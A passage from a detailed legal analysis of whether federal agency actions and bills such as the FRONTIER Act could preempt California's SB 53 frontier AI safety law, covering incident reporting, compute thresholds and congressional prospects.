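If the FCC did have the authority, its standard could be used to argue for preemption, but OES could also designate it under SB 53. OES could do so if the standard aimed to reduce catastrophic risk and required developers to report all four kinds of critical safety incident within ten days, or within 24 hours when the danger is urgent. Each developer could then opt in or keep reporting to California.

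If the same standard preempted section 22757.13, no developer would have to report to California or declare anything to OES, and the state could not punish a late federal report under SB 53. If California designated the standard early, it could argue that the two systems no longer conflicted. The FCC might reply that any separate state enforcement was itself a conflict.

A standard that covered only public information, such as a model's intended uses and test results, would be worse for California. OES could not designate it because it would not address incident reporting, but it could still displace the transparency reports in section 22757.12. The act has no equivalent of the designation clause for those reports.

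### The March 2026 framework and a new federal definition

The framework of March 20, 2026, proposed legislation to set a single national standard, but it has no legal force. Section 8 of the executive order barred the officials preparing it from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, or the state's own use of AI. Those exceptions might protect CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 also provides for, but they do not cover the duties of frontier developers.

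Any such legislation must now pass a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and that a bill they are rewriting would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one.

A later order, Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, started a 60-day process for drafting a statutory definition of "super intelligence", the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and that only Congress can adopt the definition. CDT therefore has no duty to align with the White House draft in its review of definitions. Even if Congress enacted the draft, a general definition of AI would not specify which models are at the frontier.

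### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on AI and deception. The FTC (2026) announced a 2-to-0 vote to seek comments. The Federal Register lists the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a notice with no effective date. Broadband Breakfast still called it "proposed" at the end of November.

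Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal therefore deceives them, the FTC says, even if it does so to comply with a state law. In its view, a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This is a claim of conflict preemption, and the FTC concedes that its act has no express preemption clause.

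SB 53 offers little support for this theory because the law does not tell developers how a model should answer a question. A developer might train its model to refuse to help with hacking because its framework calls for that safeguard, but according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposed statement does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

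Disclosure is also a defence under the FTC's theory, and SB 53 requires disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that state laws on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful statements to users. The defence is limited because the FTC wants disclosures prominent enough to affect what customers expect, and few customers will read a frontier AI framework on a developer's website. The firm also notes that the FTC could fall back on the obstacle argument that a state law pushes companies to alter outputs in ways they find hard to disclose fully. That argument fits a law on discriminatory outputs much better than one on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

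Final adoption of the policy statement would not change the legal position much. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads its statute, and a court would still have to decide whether the FTC Act displaces a state law. Before then, the statement could influence companies that feared an FTC investigation more than a state one.

### The Colorado suits

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the administration's main example of an excessive state law. It required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it.

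No court ruled on either suit before Colorado rewrote the act. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Broadband Breakfast describes as based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Because the suits came before the rewrite, they may have added to the pressure for it, but the timing does not prove that they caused it.

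The cases left no precedent that California or its opponents could use. A ruling on Colorado's law might not have settled much about SB 53, since a ban on discriminatory outcomes and a duty to report dangerous incidents raise different legal questions. In its July proposal, the FTC still objects to Colorado's rewritten law because companies could be liable for discrimination by their customers.

Broadband Breakfast's review mentions no suit against SB 53. The review is a short overview, so this is some evidence that nobody has sued, but not proof. Developers may have had little reason to sue, since most of the largest had published frameworks before the act required them, and OpenAI has asked California for stronger rules.

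The act's validity could also come up in a case brought under another law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI rests partly on the unfair competition law, which lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but if the Attorney General used the unfair competition law to sue over a breach of SB 53, OpenAI could argue in its defence that federal law preempts the act.

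### The case for federal action and its critics

The administration argues that separate state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In the order, it also argues that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups most, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that the United States is in a race with its adversaries.

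Much of this does not describe SB 53, which reserves its heavier duties for large frontier developers and does not regulate a model's political or social views. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because a developer may have to report one incident to several states on different deadlines. Companies also usually sell a frontier model as a single product across the country, so a rule in one large state can shape how they behave in states whose voters never chose it.

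EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) disputes that states are rushing to regulate AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, but EPIC says that over 80% went no further and that most dealt with limited uses of AI. It cites SB 53 as an example of a law that both requires transparency and promotes research. EPIC also argues that voluntary promises have failed, saying that seven AI companies did not keep the safety pledges they made in 2023. If that is right, there is reason to be cautious about the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

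EPIC's main objection is that only Congress can preempt state AI laws. It argues that the White House turned to orders and agency statements after Congress rejected a ban on such laws. EPIC is right about the measures so far, since neither an executive order nor a policy statement can displace SB 53. But its claim is too broad as a general rule, because an agency can preempt state law when Congress has given it the authority. The *Louisiana* decision, which the state attorneys general cite against the FTC, confirms this.

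## What bills in Congress would do to both clauses

A federal statute can displace SB 53 outright, which the executive orders cannot do, and lawmakers have tried several times to pass one. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A later attempt to use the fiscal year 2026 defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

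The Center for American Progress (2025) stresses that a moratorium, unlike ordinary preemption, pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard in its place. A ten-year pause starting in July 2025 could have kept California from enforcing SB 53 until 2035, with no new federal rule for OES to designate.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still have regulated what happened after a model was deployed. According to Tech Times, the draft copied SB 53's 15-day and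 24-hour deadlines for incident reports, which would have gone to both federal and state regulators.

Readers disagreed about what the draft would do to SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, which could mean copying them or replacing them.

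According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the drafters split the draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules for the most advanced models went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The act's preemption section has no three-year limit and would stay in force until Congress changed it.

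### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its structure from SB 53 but is stricter on most points.

| Point | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
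| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Theft of weights, or loss of control | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief |
| Outside audits | None required | Yearly for large developers, with continuing verification for very large ones |
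| Maximum penalty for breaking transparency or incident reporting duties | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, any frontier developer |

The spending test would cover many laboratories funded mainly by investors. A company with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties in both the bill and SB 53, because the federal test requires revenue as well as spending.

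As under SB 53, every frontier developer would publish transparency reports, and large ones would also publish a frontier AI framework and send the government regular summaries of risk from internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary would therefore have power over the content of risk assessments, which no California body has under SB 53.

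Under the bill, a yearly outside audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the safeguards behind it were good enough. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months.

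The incident rules would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, since they apply when a developer loses control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. If OpenAI's models exceeded the compute threshold, the company would have had 72 hours to report the break-in. A developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an imminent danger to life.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations. That would restore some of what California loses when a developer reports only to a federal agency, but the reports would go to the Attorney General instead of OES.

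The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal possible based on new findings. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

### Which state laws section 9(b) would bar

Under Section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", and searches in December 2026 found no outside legal analysis of the word.

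A "new" obligation most naturally means one that a state creates after the federal act. Under that reading, SB 53's existing duties would survive. If Congress wanted to override every state obligation in the three areas, it could leave out the word "new".

The sponsors seem to have meant something broader. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53 as an example. The word "enforce" gives that reading some support, because a state can enforce a law it already has. But the word also has a purpose under the narrower reading, which is to stop a state from enforcing a law it adopted in defiance of the ban.

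"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case SB 53's report to OES might be new because the federal act requires a report only to the Commerce Department. That reading is possible but strained, and a summary from a sponsor's office would not bind a court. SB 53 would probably survive as it stands, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding a date.

The bill expressly preserves four kinds of state power:

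- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for people and businesses that deploy or use AI, provided they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models;
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI;
- rules on what AI a state government buys and uses.

California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI should fall under the clause on generally applicable laws. SB 53 as a whole would not, because it applies specifically to developers. Its whistleblower protections probably lie outside the three areas, since they concern disclosures by employees rather than those required of developers.

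The ban would cover only part of the programme that Newsom's experts proposed in November. It would cover mandatory independent testing and a 48-hour reporting deadline, which would be new obligations in the listed areas. The experts also want the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Section 9(b) would not clearly cover these powers, because neither is a disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting requirement. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal emergency powers.

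### A possible gap before the federal duties start

Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. Several federal duties start much later. If the President signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the dates would be:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on new state obligations | July 1, 2027 |
| Transparency reports for new models | July 1, 2027 |
| Federal portal for incident reports | By December 28, 2027 |
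| Minimum requirements for frameworks | By December 28, 2027 |
| Existing large developers' frameworks and first compliance audits | By July 1, 2028 |
| Independent verification of very large developers | Within a year of the first licence to an organisation able to take the work |

These dates matter little if SB 53's current duties survive. On the sponsors' broader reading, California could lose its incident reports almost six months before developers had a federal portal, and its frameworks a year before federal ones were due. Congress could prevent this by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal counterpart took effect.

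### Trahan's floor proposal

Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new outline that would change section 9(b) to floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would stand. She has not released the full text.

Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

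### Three cases for the two California clauses

The table assumes that the federal incident rules stay as they are in the introduced bill.

| Question | Bar on new obligations | Federal floor | No statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do SB 53's existing duties survive? | Probably, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise | Only where they are more protective | Yes |
| Could OES designate the federal reporting rule? | Yes, if California's reporting section survives | Yes in law, but it might have nothing left to replace | There would be no such rule |
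| Would CDT have to align with the federal definitions? | Yes, as far as SB 53's purposes allow | Yes, as far as SB 53's purposes allow | There would be no such definitions |

The FRONTIER Act would be a much better candidate for designation than any existing federal text. It addresses catastrophic risk, covers all four kinds of critical safety incident, and sets an ordinary reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. Its 24-hour duty closely matches SB 53's. OES could designate it without imposing a new obligation, because each developer would choose whether to opt in. OES should wait until the federal portal opens, because developers could not file the 72-hour report without it.

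OES might later have to revoke the designation if the federal rule became too narrow. The Under Secretary could raise the federal compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If she raised it to 10^27 operations, developers would no longer have to file federal reports about a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, though SB 53 would still cover that model.

CDT would have little to change in the definition of "frontier model", since the state and federal definitions already use the same number. "Large frontier developer" would be harder to update, because replacing California's revenue test with the federal spending test would exclude a company that earned $800 million last year but spent only $600 million on AI development over three years. CDT could instead recommend keeping the $500 million revenue test and adding the federal test as a second way to qualify.

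That partial alignment would require some laboratories to publish a framework under California law for the first time. Section 9(b) might bar the Legislature from enacting the alignment, so CDT could have to recommend a change that federal law prevented California from making.

A federal floor could displace more of the current SB 53 than a bar on new obligations would, even though a floor sounds safer for California. California's 15-day reporting deadline is five times as long as the federal one, and its incident definition is narrower. Because the state rule is weaker on both points, the floor would probably displace SB 53's reporting section.

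This leaves the designation clause with very little to do:

| Federal reporting rule compared with California's | Does California's rule survive a floor? | Could OES designate the federal rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | No | Yes, but there is no state duty left to replace |
| About the same | Depends on the final text | Yes |
| Clearly weaker | Yes | No |

A developer could get much use from a designation only in the middle row. California could move out of the top row by passing a stricter reporting law. The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's experts recommended would be stricter than the federal 72-hour deadline, and if the Legislature also widened the incident definition to match, the state rule would have a strong claim to survive.

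If federal law set only a floor, CDT would still have a duty to align with federal definitions, but the Legislature would have more freedom. It could keep a revenue test that covered companies the federal test missed, or lower the compute threshold, as long as the result was more protective than federal law.

**If Congress passes no statute**, SB 53 would continue unchanged. OES would have to look to agency rules or guidance for something to designate, and CDT would not have to align with a definition that existed only in a bill. Section 9(b) would not prevent California from adopting any of the November proposals. Until the Legislature acted, though, the state would keep a reporting rule that does not cover an escape like the one in July.

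### Would a 10^25 threshold be a new obligation?

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law in July 2027 with section 9(b) as introduced, and that, starting in January 2028, the Legislature lowers California's threshold to 10^25 operations on CDT's advice. A startup with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then have to publish a transparency report for its next release and report critical safety incidents to OES, neither of which it had to do before.

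California could argue that these obligations date from 2025 and that only the group of companies owing them has changed. This argument has some force. A developer that first crosses 10^26 in 2029 also acquires new duties, and section 9(b) can hardly excuse it, because otherwise SB 53 would gradually stop applying to newcomers. But the startup has the better argument, because it would owe its duties only because of a law passed after the federal act, while that developer owes them under the 2025 law.

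The bill's definitions offer a more promising defence. Its first two areas, disclosure and auditing, concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under federal law. On a literal reading, those two areas do not include state rules about such a model, so California could require the startup's transparency report.

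The defence is weak for incident reporting, because that area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not mention frontier models. California's new threshold might therefore be valid for transparency reports but invalid for incident reports, which legislators seem unlikely to have intended. A court might avoid this result by reading "catastrophic risk" more broadly in section 9 than in the rest of the bill, but that would defeat the whole extension.

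Even then, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should keep their existing duties for those models. SB 53 gives way only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it, so the 10^26 threshold could survive even if the lower one is preempted.

California could raise its threshold freely, because that would remove obligations, but it could not lower it. The federal Under Secretary could also only raise the federal threshold, although the bill tells her to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason to lower one. If a dangerous capability came to need a tenth as much compute, neither California nor the Under Secretary could lower the threshold in response, and Congress would have to pass another law.

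The outcome could depend on whether California or Congress acts first. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 before the federal act passed, that figure would be existing law. California would also have a good argument that a schedule of future reductions was existing law if the Legislature had enacted it first, even though some reductions took effect later. Section 9(b) thus gives California a reason to act quickly on CDT's first report.

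### Who decides which law is more protective?

The 10^25 threshold would be easier to defend under a federal floor, because it would cover more models while leaving the existing ones covered. Other comparisons between state and federal rules have no obvious answer, and Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, does not say who would make them.

A company that earned $800 million last year and spent $600 million on AI over three years must have a framework under California law but not under the federal bill. The reverse is true for a company that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over the same three years. California's law is therefore more protective against the first company and less protective against the second, so either law could defensibly be called more protective overall.

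If Congress gave no instruction, the courts would decide, probably after a developer sued or defended itself against a penalty. Companies might wait years for a ruling and would have to prepare for both sets of rules in the meantime. Different courts could also rank the same two rules differently.

Congress could give the decision to the Under Secretary. That would be faster, but it would let an administration hostile to state AI laws decide whether those laws remain in force. The Clean Air Act, which the Center for American Progress cites as a good model of a federal baseline, shows the risk. For car emissions, it requires California to obtain a waiver from the federal environmental agency, and one administration has withdrawn a waiver that an earlier one granted.

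A better-drafted federal floor would compare federal and state law one duty at a time and let a developer comply with both by meeting the stricter version of each duty. Congress could also state that SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws survive, which would settle the status of their current text but not of later amendments.

### Sponsors, industry and states

Supporters of the introduced bill want a single set of rules. One of them, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte has long favoured preemption and supported the 2025 moratorium, according to LawAI. Trahan now accepts that some differences between states should remain.

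OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that it wanted California to recognise federal and international frameworks. Hendrix reports that two large software trade groups supported the June draft. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, argued that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

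His association estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of SB 53, which applies to only a few developers.

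On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress opposing the June draft's freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill used the 10^26 threshold and a 15-day reporting deadline. The White House called that bill "unfixable", and it died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Utah passed the bill after Congress enacted section 9(b), the bill's reporting duty would be new under any reading.

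Fiefia accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but Keith reports that Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption because three years is "a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from the June draft. The introduced bill sets no time limit on preemption, so his objection applies to it with more force.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. LawAI also opposed the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act's narrower list of subjects moves partway towards such a bill, although its preemption is permanent. EPIC's Alan Butler told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts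 resolve direct conflicts, which would make a broad preemption clause unnecessary.

### Prospects after the 2026 elections

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to introduce it again.

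Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass Trahan's version in the House. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans to vote with them.

President Trump could also veto it. A floor would keep the stricter state laws that his executive order set out to remove. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A ceiling would be easier for Trump to accept, but it would have to pass a Democratic House that may prefer its own framework. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. California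 should probably plan on having no federal statute for at least the first part of 2027.

Other proposals could overtake the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of a bipartisan bill. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent testing and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

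A Senate draft would affect California more directly. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. OES could not designate a duty of care alone, because such a duty sets no standard for reporting incidents. If the bill overrode SB 53 without adding a reporting standard, California would lose its incident reports, and developers would have no equivalent federal duty to report them.
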